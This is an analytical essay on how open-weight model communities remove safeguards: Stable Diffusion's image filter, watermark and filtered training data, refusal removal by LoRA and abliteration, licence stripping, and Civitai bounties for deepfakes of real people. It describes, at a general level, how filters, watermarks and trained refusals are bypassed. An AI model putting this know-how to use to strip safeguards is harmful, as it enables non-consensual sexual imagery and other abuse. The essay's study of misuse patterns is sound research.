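# How user demand decides which safeguards open-source communities strip out first

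## Safeguards in open models and how demand for removing them is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download and alter. A person who has the weights can run the model on their own computer without going through its developer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are open-weight language models, and Stable Diffusion is an open-weight image generator. Most developers release such models with safeguards, such as filters, trained refusals and licence terms, meant to stop a model or its users from doing certain things. Other people then remove some of these safeguards and publish the result. They target some safeguards within days of a release and leave others alone. Whether user demand explains which safeguards they target first depends on how one defines a safeguard and measures demand.

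People alter models in a few standard ways. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, and the result is called a fine-tune. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small add-on file that achieves much of the same effect without changing the original weights, so it is easy to make and share. A quantised copy stores each weight with less precision. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, 16 at 16 bits and roughly 4 at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop.

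Most of these files end up on model hubs, sites where people publish and download models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million of them, and Civitai specialises in image models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, eighteen of them made directly from IBM's model. If somebody removes a safeguard from a model, the models derived from it usually lack that safeguard too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a sample of compressed copies of "uncensored" models, the community's name for versions meant to refuse little or nothing. The copies answered 68% of harmful requests, and the models they came from answered 72%.

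### Where a safeguard can sit

The easiest safeguards to remove are in the software around a model. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked each finished picture before showing it, and AI agents often ask for a user's approval before they act. Anyone who runs the model also runs this software, so they can disable these safeguards with no retraining and almost no money. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call filters like Stable Diffusion's trivial to disable.

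Refusals are harder to remove because developers train them into the model's weights. Removing a language model's refusal to write phishing emails, for example, means changing the model itself, which used to take some skill. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that used LoRA in 2024 to undo most of the protections of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that did the same to Llama 2 with 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Abliteration, a later method, edits the weights to suppress refusals without any retraining. By May 2026 an automated tool could do it in a few minutes, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story in which the head of an AI security company said a $400 laptop was enough.

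Abliteration works because a model's refusals on very different subjects depend largely on one shared internal mechanism. Someone who wants a model to write explicit fiction therefore tends to get one that will also discuss malware. This makes demand hard to measure, because the loss of a malware safeguard doesn't prove that anyone asked for its removal.

A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material. Leaving out papers on dangerous biology is the usual example. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), estimates that this is ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues add that it seems to work for whole fields of science and much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. The cost of undoing it is uncertain. Outside testers have typically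 needed at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning to break defences added after training, while models trained on filtered data have withstood thousands. But thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars in computing. Finding suitable data to train on could be harder, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

A licence does not technically prevent any use of a model. Google's Gemma licence forbids using the model for pornography and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the terms too, but an uploader can shed those terms in practice by putting a different licence on the page. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from restrictive to permissive. Gemma's changed most often to the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences,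 which have no such restrictions. They read this as a preference for openness that outweighs the fear of enforcement. But carelessness would produce much the same pattern. About 30% of derivative models carry documentation that a program wrote, and an uploader who accepts automatic text may not have thought hard about the licence either. Although many uploaders of derivatives drop restrictions on use, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's download records, found that a growing share of downloads went to models whose licences include acceptable-use policies.

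The last place for a safeguard is the hub, which can ban certain models or hide them behind a warning. Hugging Face mostly acts on user complaints, and Lin and colleagues found its adult-content flag on about 17% of the models they classed as uncensored. Uploaders can get round a ban by opening another account or moving to another site, and a third of the uncensored models had also spread to five other platforms. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of how people make and redistribute such models, records the removal of one large account that had published 936 compressed versions, though copies persisted elsewhere. Even so, Bengio and colleagues consider takedowns a significant barrier to casual misuse.

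### Removal, jailbreaking and switching

Users can get past a refusal without changing the model's weights. This is called jailbreaking, and it means wording a request so that the model answers despite its safeguards, for example by placing the question in a story. The same wording may fail on the next request or the next version of the model. An uncensored model answers the question when asked directly, and does so for anyone who downloads it. Jailbreaks are also evidence of demand, but they produce no modified models to count.

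Other users switch to a model that never had the safeguard. Many developers publish a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to refuse requests. Lin and colleagues count base models as uncensored, which affects their statistics a good deal. The most downloaded model on their list is the original Mistral 7B, with almost 20 million downloads, and nobody had removed anything from it. Together with GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo, all older base models, it accounts for about 50 million of the roughly 179 million downloads that their averages imply. Some of the people who downloaded these models surely wanted one that would not refuse, but many more probably wanted a starting point for fine-tuning, which is what base models are for.

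### Signs of demand

Revealed demand is what users want, as shown by what they download, request, pay for or use. It has an advantage over surveys, where people may be reluctant to say what they want from an uncensored model. But each measure covers a different group of people.

Downloads are the most common measure of demand. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face does not publish download counts per user. Someone who starts a new cloud machine every morning may download the same model every day, while a hosting company can serve all its customers from a single download. About a tenth of the repositories in Sokhansanj's sample had no download count. Many downloads are also automated. For example, automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly fetch the same small, outdated model. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was a detector of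 explicit images, which a website might use to moderate uploads. If downloads measured demand accurately, this safeguard would be the model that Hugging Face users wanted most.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* has the most careful figures because it uses Hugging Face's own records from June 2020 to August 2025, which count at most one download per user, per model, per day. The study excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and its main analysis ignores downloads more than a year after a model's creation, on the theory that later traffic is largely automatic. That one-year window suits the question of what people remove first. However, some analyses credit each download of a derivative to the original model it descends from, so a download of an uncensored Llama counts as demand for Llama, and the demand for removing refusals isn't measured.

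Likes are closer to an expressed opinion than downloads are, but few people leave them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected 2.67 million models on 28 February 2026. After they excluded recent and very small models, 967,002 remained, of which only 66,909 (about 7%) had at least two likes. Among these, the rank correlation between likes and downloads over the previous 30 days was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ranking safeguards by likes could therefore give quite different results from ranking them by downloads. I expect likes to measure demand worst for models that people are embarrassed to use, though none of these studies tests that.

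Likes come closer to an expressed opinion, but few people bother. 

Requests are another sign of demand. They take effort, and people make them before the model exists. Some Civitai users offer rewards for models they want. A reward shows how much one user wants a model but gives little indication of how many others do. On Hugging Face, the largest redistributor of uncensored language models takes public requests for quantised (compressed) versions, and 10a Labs counted about 3,000 discussions there. Each original model in the 10a Labs survey had an average of 2.4 quantised copies, but one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800, or more than nine each. This unevenness suggests that redistributors respond to demand. However, the work is partly automated, so some copies exist that nobody requested, and people who can quantise a model themselves don't need to ask. In Sokhansanj's sample, quantised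 versions made up nearly half of the repositories but only a tenth of the tracked downloads.

Share of usage would be the best measure of demand if anyone could observe it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of hosted models, ranks them by how much its customers use them. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 it offered in October 2025. That count is a poor measure of demand, because people who want such a model mostly run it at home, where no developer can see what they ask. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter's figures because its users are a limited group and the rankings favour models that are hard to get through other services. The only evidence about local use is anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions accounts on X whose owners said they made pornography with abliterated models, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help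 with scam calls.

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored language model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. Only 92 projects, under 6%, were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Yet when Lin and colleagues searched uploaders' descriptions of 11,598 models for stated purposes, about 30% mentioned sexual role-play. The results probably differ because the two studies looked at different people. A role-player can load a model into an existing chat program, while a security tester often needs to write a new program. Convenience also affects the GitHub figures. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its presence in the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

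All these measures depend on classing models as uncensored, usually based on what uploaders write. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" but also for "roleplay", which describes a use rather than a missing safeguard. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results, discarded 30% of them as irrelevant, and did not have people check the rest. Models classed as uncensored also do not answer every harmful request. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of them and found that they answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for ordinary models, but the uncensored models answered only 40% of the requests for adult content.

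### Dating a removal

Working out which safeguard was removed first requires dates, but the obvious source, Hugging Face's model creation dates, is unreliable for models created before 2 March 2022. According to its documentation, Hugging Face began storing these dates only on that day, and Laufer and colleagues confirmed that every older model carries that same date.

Lin and colleagues report that the first 36 uncensored models, including GPT-J and GPT-Neo, appeared on 2 March 2022. That is the day the record-keeping started, so the models were on the hub by then but may have been uploaded earlier. Several of them are base models that never had refusals, so even their true upload dates would not mark the start of safeguard removal. Dates after March 2022 are reliable for the files that remain. However, a researcher who searches the hub today will miss any early version that its uploader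 or the hub has since deleted, and will date the first removal too late.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the order in which people remove safeguards is that they start with the ones most users want gone. If that is right, complaints and requests should accumulate before a removal, and a safeguard that few users mind should survive even where it would be easy to remove. Downloads of an uncensored model are weak evidence for this explanation, since they come after someone has made the model and may reflect its availability as much as earlier demand.

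If difficulty alone decided the order, communities would remove outside filters first, then refusals, and then try to undo the filtering of training data, whatever users thought of each. Demand often predicts the same order, so its effect is easiest to see when an easily removed safeguard survives or when people go to great trouble to remove a difficult one.

The availability of tools might matter more than either. A method can remain in research papers for a year or more until somebody packages it for people who don't read them. After an automated tool for removing refusals came out in late 2025, the number of newly uncensored language models released each month nearly quadrupled by 10a Labs' count, and users' dislike of refusals is unlikely to have grown as fast. But new GitHub applications had begun to increase months earlier, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025,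 as Ollama made existing models easier to run. Tools for making uncensored models may therefore affect a different stage than tools for running them.

Legal or commercial exposure, finally, is what a publisher could lose if something goes wrong. An anonymous hobbyist risks little by ignoring a licence, but a hub or a company could lose its reputation, banking services and customers, so it may keep a safeguard that its users want removed. On this view, how quickly a safeguard is removed should depend on who would have to publish the result. Commercial interests can also encourage removal. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models, commissioned one from a well-known producer, and according to 10a Labs, community redistributors then released 73 repackaged versions of it.

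## Stable Diffusion in 2022: the image filter and the filtered training data

In its first four months, Stable Diffusion had two safeguards against sexual images. The version Stability AI released in August 2022 came with a filter on finished pictures. For version 2.0, in November, the company instead removed nude and pornographic images from the training data. Users objected to both. They could switch off the filter in moments, but undoing the change to the training data meant retraining the model. The two releases are therefore a fairly good test of how much the difficulty of removing a safeguard matters when demand stays about the same.

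### August 2022

Stability AI, which funded and distributed Stable Diffusion, first gave the model to researchers on 10 August, with no filter on the output. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) puts the number of researchers at just over a thousand. The model soon leaked. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, an entry dated 17 August, describes reports that users of the forum 4chan had a copy before the public release and made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) traces the safety filter to a code change three days before the public release of 22 August, so the first people to make pornography with the model had no filter to remove.

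Stability AI's announcement of the public version, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described the filter as a classifier that was on by default and could be readily adjusted by users. The filter's stated purpose was to remove images the user might not want to see. That is closer to a content preference than a restriction, and the company relied on the licence to cover legal and ethical use.

The filter was in the developers' sample code and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's toolkit for running image generators, but not in the weights. Boykis explained in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that people who downloaded the model and ran it on their own hardware had no filter. It is hard to say when somebody first shared a version without one, because any program that loaded the weights and left out the filter would count, and so would the leaked copy.

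On 24 August, two days after the public release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with Stable Diffusion for breaking its rule against non-consensual intimate media. The timing gives a rough upper limit on how long the filter delayed users. Some of those images may have come from the leaked model or slipped past the filter, but the filter plainly held almost nobody back for as long as a week. The ban also removed three places where researchers could have counted early users.

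Some people switched the filter off because it blocked harmless images, not because they wanted pornography. Boykis got a black square instead of a picture of dolphins. When Rando and colleagues asked for a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a project on reducing inappropriate images, used other classifiers for its measurements because the built-in one raised so many false alarms.

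The filter also used 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed, according to the documentation of InvokeAI, a popular program for running the model. InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker* reports that the filter would not run properly on cards with less than 6 gigabytes and that it reduced the size of the pictures other cards could produce. It added about a second per image, which most people would not notice. The memory use gave owners of cheap graphics cards a good reason to turn the filter off even when generating landscapes. InvokeAI's users could do this in the settings menu without downloading a modified model, so their choices do not appear in any download count.

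### What the filter covered

The filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. After Stable Diffusion made a picture, the software computed its embedding and compared it with 17 stored embeddings, each of which stood for a forbidden concept. It measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Each concept had its own threshold, and if the picture's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black image. If the picture was close to any of three additional "special care" concepts, the software lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which made the filter slightly stricter.

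The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues tested a long list of candidates and recovered 15 of the 17 words exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 were sexual, and the three special care concepts were depictions of children. None of the filter's concepts concerned violence or gore, and the filter let through the violent images the researchers requested, including some of children. It also didn't limit realistic pictures of public figures. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to spare users exposure to explicit content.

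Users can only remove a safeguard that exists, which limits any ranking of safeguards by demand. Restrictions on sexual content were the first that users removed from open image models, but Stable Diffusion's filter had no other restrictions. The model's documentation listed extreme violence and impersonation without consent as misuse, but users could ignore that text without altering anything. We can't tell from the events of August 2022 whether people who make horror art would have complained just as loudly if the filter had also blocked gore, or whether hardly anyone would have cared.

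A broader filter might not have shown which safeguards users most wanted to remove either. One switch controlled all 17 concepts, so a user who turned the filter off because it blocked a picture of a dolphin also turned off its stricter treatment of images of children. If the filter had covered gore as well, the same switch would have disabled that check too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from April 2022, had separate measures against explicit content and celebrity names. But OpenAI kept the weights private, so users could not remove one measure and keep the other.

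### The watermark

Stable Diffusion's sample code also added an invisible watermark to each picture so that others could identify it as machine-made. Like the filter, the watermark was extra software, and Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Stable Signature* that it could be removed by changing a single line of code. Popular versions of the software dropped it, though there is much less evidence that users had asked them to.

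InvokeAI leaves the watermark off by default. Its documentation says that the watermark makes files moderately larger and that some people report it degrades image quality. The developers still encourage users to turn it on for pictures they share online, since unmarked AI images could contaminate the training data of future models. There is little sign of user pressure here. The developers seem to have thought the watermark was worthwhile but should be optional.

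The record of another widely used interface, by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111, is more ambiguous. It once had a setting to leave out the watermark, which was off by default and carried a warning that using it might be unethical. *Remove "do not add watermark to images" option*, a contributor's proposal that AUTOMATIC1111 later accepted, deleted three lines, which contained the setting, its warning and the entry that installed the watermarking library. None of these lines applied the watermark, so the code that did had probably been removed already, leaving the setting without a function. The change has no stated reason, but it looks like routine cleanup.

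People did complain when they could see the watermark. Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from 2023, used a different watermark, and in a discussion titled *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, a user posted two pictures of a burger to show the specks it left. Another had noticed red dots. One participant suspected that the watermark was meant to track users. A student feared that it would distort a set of synthetic training images, and assumed that earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had no watermark. They did have one, but apparently it was easy to use them for months without finding out.

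The newer watermark was fragile as well as visible. A participant reported that JPEG compression, which most pictures on the web go through, cut the share of its bits that a detector read correctly from 85% to 56%. Guessing would get about 50%. Fernandez and colleagues had already shown a sturdier method, which trains the watermark into the part of the model that draws the final picture, so deleting a line of code would no longer remove it. The training took about a minute on one graphics processor. Their detector recognised 99% of unaltered watermarked images and wrongly flagged about one in a billion images without the watermark.

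Companies have often left watermarks out too. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38%. They suggest that providers often want to offer customers pictures with no sign of their origin. That may be a form of demand, but it comes from paying customers of commercial services and doesn't explain why volunteers dropped a mark that few people had noticed. Convenience is a better explanation, because the watermark was of no use to the person making the picture and keeping it meant maintaining one more piece of software.

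### Version 2.0

Stability AI released version 2.0 on 24 November 2022. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the new training data on the chat service Discord: "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model". (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual images.) A model that has learned to draw both children and sex can combine them into child sexual abuse material, so the training data had to leave out one or the other. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque also argued that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. He compared the new version to a pizza base, to which people could add their own toppings by fine-tuning.

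Many users were angry. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quoted one who called the change censorship and thought the choice belonged to the end user. Creative Bloq reported more practical objections. One person said the filter used to clean the data reacted to "every other classical painting", and another said a model could not draw well what it had never seen. People with no interest in pornography could share these complaints about quality, since artists also learn anatomy from nudes.

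Version 2.0 also made it harder to produce celebrities and imitate particular artists. Users had treated the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist, as shorthand for high quality, but adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer had much effect. Users suspected that the company had removed artists' work to avoid lawsuits. Mostaque denied any specific filtering of artists. Version 2.0 used a new component for interpreting text, and he said the old one, from OpenAI, could recognize many more artists and celebrities. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* judged that the loss of artists' names made people angriest. If so, a good part of the protest in November was about something other than the filtered nudity, and the volume of complaints doesn't measure the demand for nudity.

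The company partly relented on 7 December, thirteen days after version 2.0, when it released version 2.1, which it had trained further on data with a less restrictive filter. The developer, not the community, first loosened this safeguard in an official release, when few outsiders could have afforded to do so on the same scale.

After version 2.0 came out, Unstable Diffusion, a Discord community for AI-generated pornography, planned to break away from Stability AI's models and raise money for its own. It shared its name with one of the three forums that Reddit had banned in August. By late 2022 it had a team of more than a dozen people, and several hundred donors gave it over $2,500 a month. In GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter*, the group said that $25,000 would pay for training on 75 million pictures: roughly 25 million anime and cosplay images, 25 million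 from artists' portfolio sites and 25 million photographs.

Unstable Diffusion's Kickstarter campaign attracted pledges quickly. *Kickstarter shut down the campaign for AI porn group Unstable Diffusion* (2022) reports that 867 backers pledged more than $56,000, about $65 each and over twice the goal. This is better evidence of demand than complaints on a forum, because the backers were willing to pay. In December, Kickstarter, which was rethinking its rules on AI projects, closed the campaign early, and the backers got their money back. Artists had also objected to the project, so pornography was not the only reason it was awkward to host.

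A company's decision about what it was willing to host, then, stopped this project. It is less certain whether the budget would have been enough. Fernandez and colleagues put the computing cost of training the original Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, more than ten times what the campaign raised. Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch, so $25,000 may have been realistic, but the group would still have had to gather and label millions of pictures.

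### Staying with the older model

Most users had the easier option of ignoring version 2.0. Stability AI could not withdraw the models already on people's computers, and as one user quoted by The Verge pointed out, anyone who wanted nude images of celebrities could already make them. Version 1.5 had come out only in October. Its training data included sexual images, its text component recognised artists' names, and tools already existed for adapting models of its generation.

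The clearest evidence that people stayed with version 1.5 comes from an unrepresentative group, offenders who generate child sexual abuse material. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, found that version 1.5 was still the most popular base model among these offenders two years after its release. They most often used versions that had been further trained on adult pornography. Thorn attributes the particular risk of 1.5 partly to the abuse images in its training data and partly to its training on explicit pictures of adults alongside ordinary pictures of children. Mostaque wanted to avoid the latter combination in version 2.0. The filtering may well have made version 2.0 less useful to these offenders, but it had no effect on version 1.5.

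Offenders' choices are a limited guide to everyone else's, and the evidence about ordinary hobbyists is weaker. InvokeAI's page on the filter, last updated in July 2023, discusses models based on version 1.5 and mentions Stable Diffusion XL, but leaves out version 2. Kamachee and colleagues likewise trace the tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent to derivatives of the 1.x models. Some people surely retrained version 2.0 on nudity, as Mostaque had invited them to, but there is no good count of how many. Most hobbyists would have had little reason to do so while 1.5 worked.

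Researchers at Stanford later found that LAION-5B, the image collection behind Stable Diffusion, contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. They called for models built on the older version 1.5 to be withdrawn if they lacked proper safeguards. Responsibility for 1.5 was unclear. Runway had released it, building on work with a research group in Munich, and Stability AI had supplied the computing. Stability AI's commitments in *Stable Safety* cover versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which would exclude 1.5.

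Demand for removing the two safeguards was probably similar, since they restricted the same kind of picture and affected many of the same people three months apart. Users removed the image filter within days, while the filtered training data was still affecting version 2.0 when most people had lost interest in the model. The filter took less effort to remove, which may explain part of the difference. But users who wanted sexual images got them in both cases, and in November they did so without removing anything, by using an older, unfiltered model. Filtering data can only hold back a community that lacks such a model of comparable quality. In late 2022 the older model was a month old, and users thought it was better for many purposes.

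### Later image and video models

The evidence since 2022 is mixed on whether filtering works better over time, as newer models improve and make old ones less attractive. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Stability AI released in June 2024, often produced badly deformed human bodies. Many users again guessed that removing nudity from the training data was to blame, but other faults in training could have had the same result. Flux, a family of models that Black Forest Labs launched later that summer, soon became a popular alternative. Kamachee and colleagues name Stable Diffusion and Flux as the main image models behind realistic sexual deepfakes. This fits the idea that users move to whichever open model restricts them least, but Flux also made better pictures and would probably have attracted them anyway.

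Their figures for video allow a better comparison because they show each model's share of both sexual material and everything else. They counted Reddit search results for ten families of open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, in three general and three sexual forums. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 16% of the results in the general forums and 40% in the sexual ones. On Civitai and a site that archives its models, Wan accounted for 41% of the results for ordinary models and 62% of those for sexual ones.

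Search results are a crude measure and sometimes conflict. LTX-Video made up under 1% of results in Reddit's sexual forums and 11% in its general ones, yet on Civitai and the archive its share of sexual models was more than twice its share of ordinary ones. Stable Video Diffusion had the most results in both kinds of Reddit forum, perhaps partly because a search for its name also finds posts about Stable Diffusion.

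Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who release capable video models without filtering their training data or adding adequate safeguards contribute foreseeably to abuse. The search results alone can't establish that filtering makes the difference, because they don't record why people chose one model over another. But general popularity doesn't fully explain those choices. Mochi 1 accounted for 14% of the ordinary models in the Civitai and archive searches, a larger share than Stable Video Diffusion, but only 0.7% of the sexual ones.

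## Civitai: models of real people and paid requests

Civitai opened in November 2022, the month Stability AI released a version of Stable Diffusion trained without nudity. It became the most active site for sharing add-ons that teach an image model to draw something it draws badly or not at all, such as a cartoon character, a sexual pose or a particular actress. An add-on for a real person is an unusual way to defeat a safeguard because it supplies a face the model didn't know, rather than taking anything out of the model. The main obstacles to such add-ons are laws, licence terms and Civitai's own rules, which it tightened several times in 2024 and 2025. Civitai also ran a market where users paid one another for models and pictures, which left an unusually direct record of what they wanted.

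### Bounties

Civitai calls these paid requests bounties. A user describes what they want, usually with example pictures, and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which costs a dollar per thousand. Other users submit entries, and the requester rewards one or more of them.

Unlike a download, a bounty costs money and is posted before the model exists, so the model's availability can't have prompted the request. Requesters also state in the description what they couldn't get elsewhere. Bounties still leave out demand from people who can make their own add-ons, and people who want something forbidden have good reason not to ask for it in public.

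*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025, nearly all of those publicly listed. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter and 30% for images, so most requesters wanted a tool they could reuse and share rather than a single picture.

Ghosh and colleagues first identified adult requests by Civitai's picture ratings, which run from PG to XXX. They counted a bounty as adult if any of its example pictures was rated R or above. That covered 43% of bounties, and 17% had at least one XXX picture. Some people request adult content only in writing, so the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, sort the remaining bounties into eight themes. They had already compared its choices with a person's on 150 bounties, and agreement was fairly good (0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect).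 Including these written requests raised the adult share to 48%. Fictional characters were the second most common theme, at 30%.

"Adult" is broader than pornography here, since Civitai's R rating also covers graphic violence and death. As a check, the researchers ran OpenAI's moderation system on the pictures, and it flagged sexual content in 1,092 bounties, violence in 697 and graphic violence in 36. Civitai's users could request gore as well as sex, but very few did. Stable Diffusion's original filter had never blocked gore.

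Adult requests made up more than half of the weekly total by September 2024, and their share kept rising. It was highest for video, at 69%. Adult bounties paid only slightly more than the others, averaging $6.00 compared with $5.30, though amounts varied widely in both groups. Each group's bounties totaled a little under $14,000. Some requesters arranged further payments in the comments, so the true sums are higher. The average bounty was still small compared with the roughly $65 that the average backer pledged to Unstable Diffusion's Kickstarter campaign. Adult content led because so many requests were for it, and there is little sign that each requester wanted it more intensely.

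Requests for real people were much rarer. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to pick out 346 candidates, had a person check them all, and confirmed 323, just under 7% of the total. Of these, 299 appeared innocent and 24 were explicit. For bounties with explicit pictures, GPT-4.1 worked only from titles and descriptions because it would not process such images. It would have missed any request that identified its target only by photograph, so 323 is probably an undercount, especially of the sexual requests.

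Women were the targets of 289 requests and men of 31. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers and adult performers. When Civitai launched the feature, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a private person with no significant presence online. An influencer targeted by another bounty told 404 Media that the internet "seems like a place out of control". In four of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues read, the requester claimed that the pictures showed themselves or their spouse, in one case only after other users had questioned the request. Civitai had no procedure for the person in the pictures to confirm the claim.

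A few obsessive users cannot explain why there were so many adult requests, since these were spread more evenly among requesters than non-adult requests or requests for real people, though the differences are modest. The most active fifth of requesters posted 49% of the adult bounties, 53% of the non-adult ones and 56% of those for real people. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone posts equally often and 1 if one person posts everything, was 0.37 for adult requests, 0.41 for non-adult ones and 0.45 for real people.

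Civitai's rules allowed only "work-safe", non-commercial pictures of real people. It put a notice of this rule on many of these bounties, with a way for the person depicted to request removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the innocent-looking requests but only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58%). Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site when they wrote up their results.

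Eighty-four percent of all bounties ended in an award, but people who ask for free do far worse. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) covers 282,154 posts from 4chan threads about sexual deepfakes between June and November 2025. The posts included 17,702 requests for pictures, and only 62 of these (0.4%) got a direct reply with a picture or a tool. The study's software missed some replies, and the two groups were asking for different things, but the gap is very large. Unpaid requests show that many people want something, but a reward of a few dollars seems to be enough to get it made.

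### Models of real people

Real people were a small part of the bounties but a larger part of what Civitai hosted. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models with the site's "Celebrity" tag, nearly all meant for making photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times per model. The hundred most popular models accounted for only about a tenth of those downloads, so the demand was spread across many different people. More than a thousand models had a tag for Instagram, and one of the targets had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

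Fewer people supplied the models. At least one of these models had been uploaded by 2,804 users, half of whom had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500, so few people can have made them for the tips.

Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were for making pictures of identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women. Models of real people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux ones. Uploads to Civitai's "Celebrity" category jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. In December, 44% of the Flux adapters in the sample were of real people.

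The number of people who wanted such pictures is unlikely to have risen that fast. Flux made better pictures than earlier open models, and people could make an adapter for a real person on a home computer. The better tool seems to have met demand that already existed. August 2024 was also when Civitai banned bounties for real people, and the ban had no visible effect on uploads.

It is hard to say how many of these models people used for sexual images. Only 15% were tagged "sexy" and 0.1% "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. The ban covered only what appeared on the site, so a model could stay if its sample pictures were not sexual, whatever it produced on a user's own computer. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole. A few uploaders were open about sexual use, and one wrote that the training pictures had been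 explicit.

Of Civitai's hundred most downloaded models of real people, 97 were of women, and 71 were of musicians or people in film and television. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) describes nearly the same pattern on a site that existed only for sexual deepfake videos, where women made up 95% of the most common targets and actors and musicians appeared in 88% of the videos. Visitors had watched that site's 43,000 videos more than 1.5 billion times by November 2023. Ordinary fans would presumably have downloaded more models of men from Civitai, although some users surely did want innocent pictures of an actress they admired.

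Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models made to produce them. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for generating child sexual abuse material and removed another five to ten models a month, so some users clearly wanted to break this rule too. Civitai enforced it better because it checked for violations before publication and had much more to fear from letting them through.

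### What the most popular add-ons are for

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 40 million Civitai images and more than 230,000 models. Civitai had flagged 33,804 add-ons, or 15%, as depicting a real person, close to the total Hawkins and colleagues reached using a different label. The adult share of images posted to the site rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These shares may be partly inflated, because automatic classifiers mislabel pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, and most people in Civitai's images are women.

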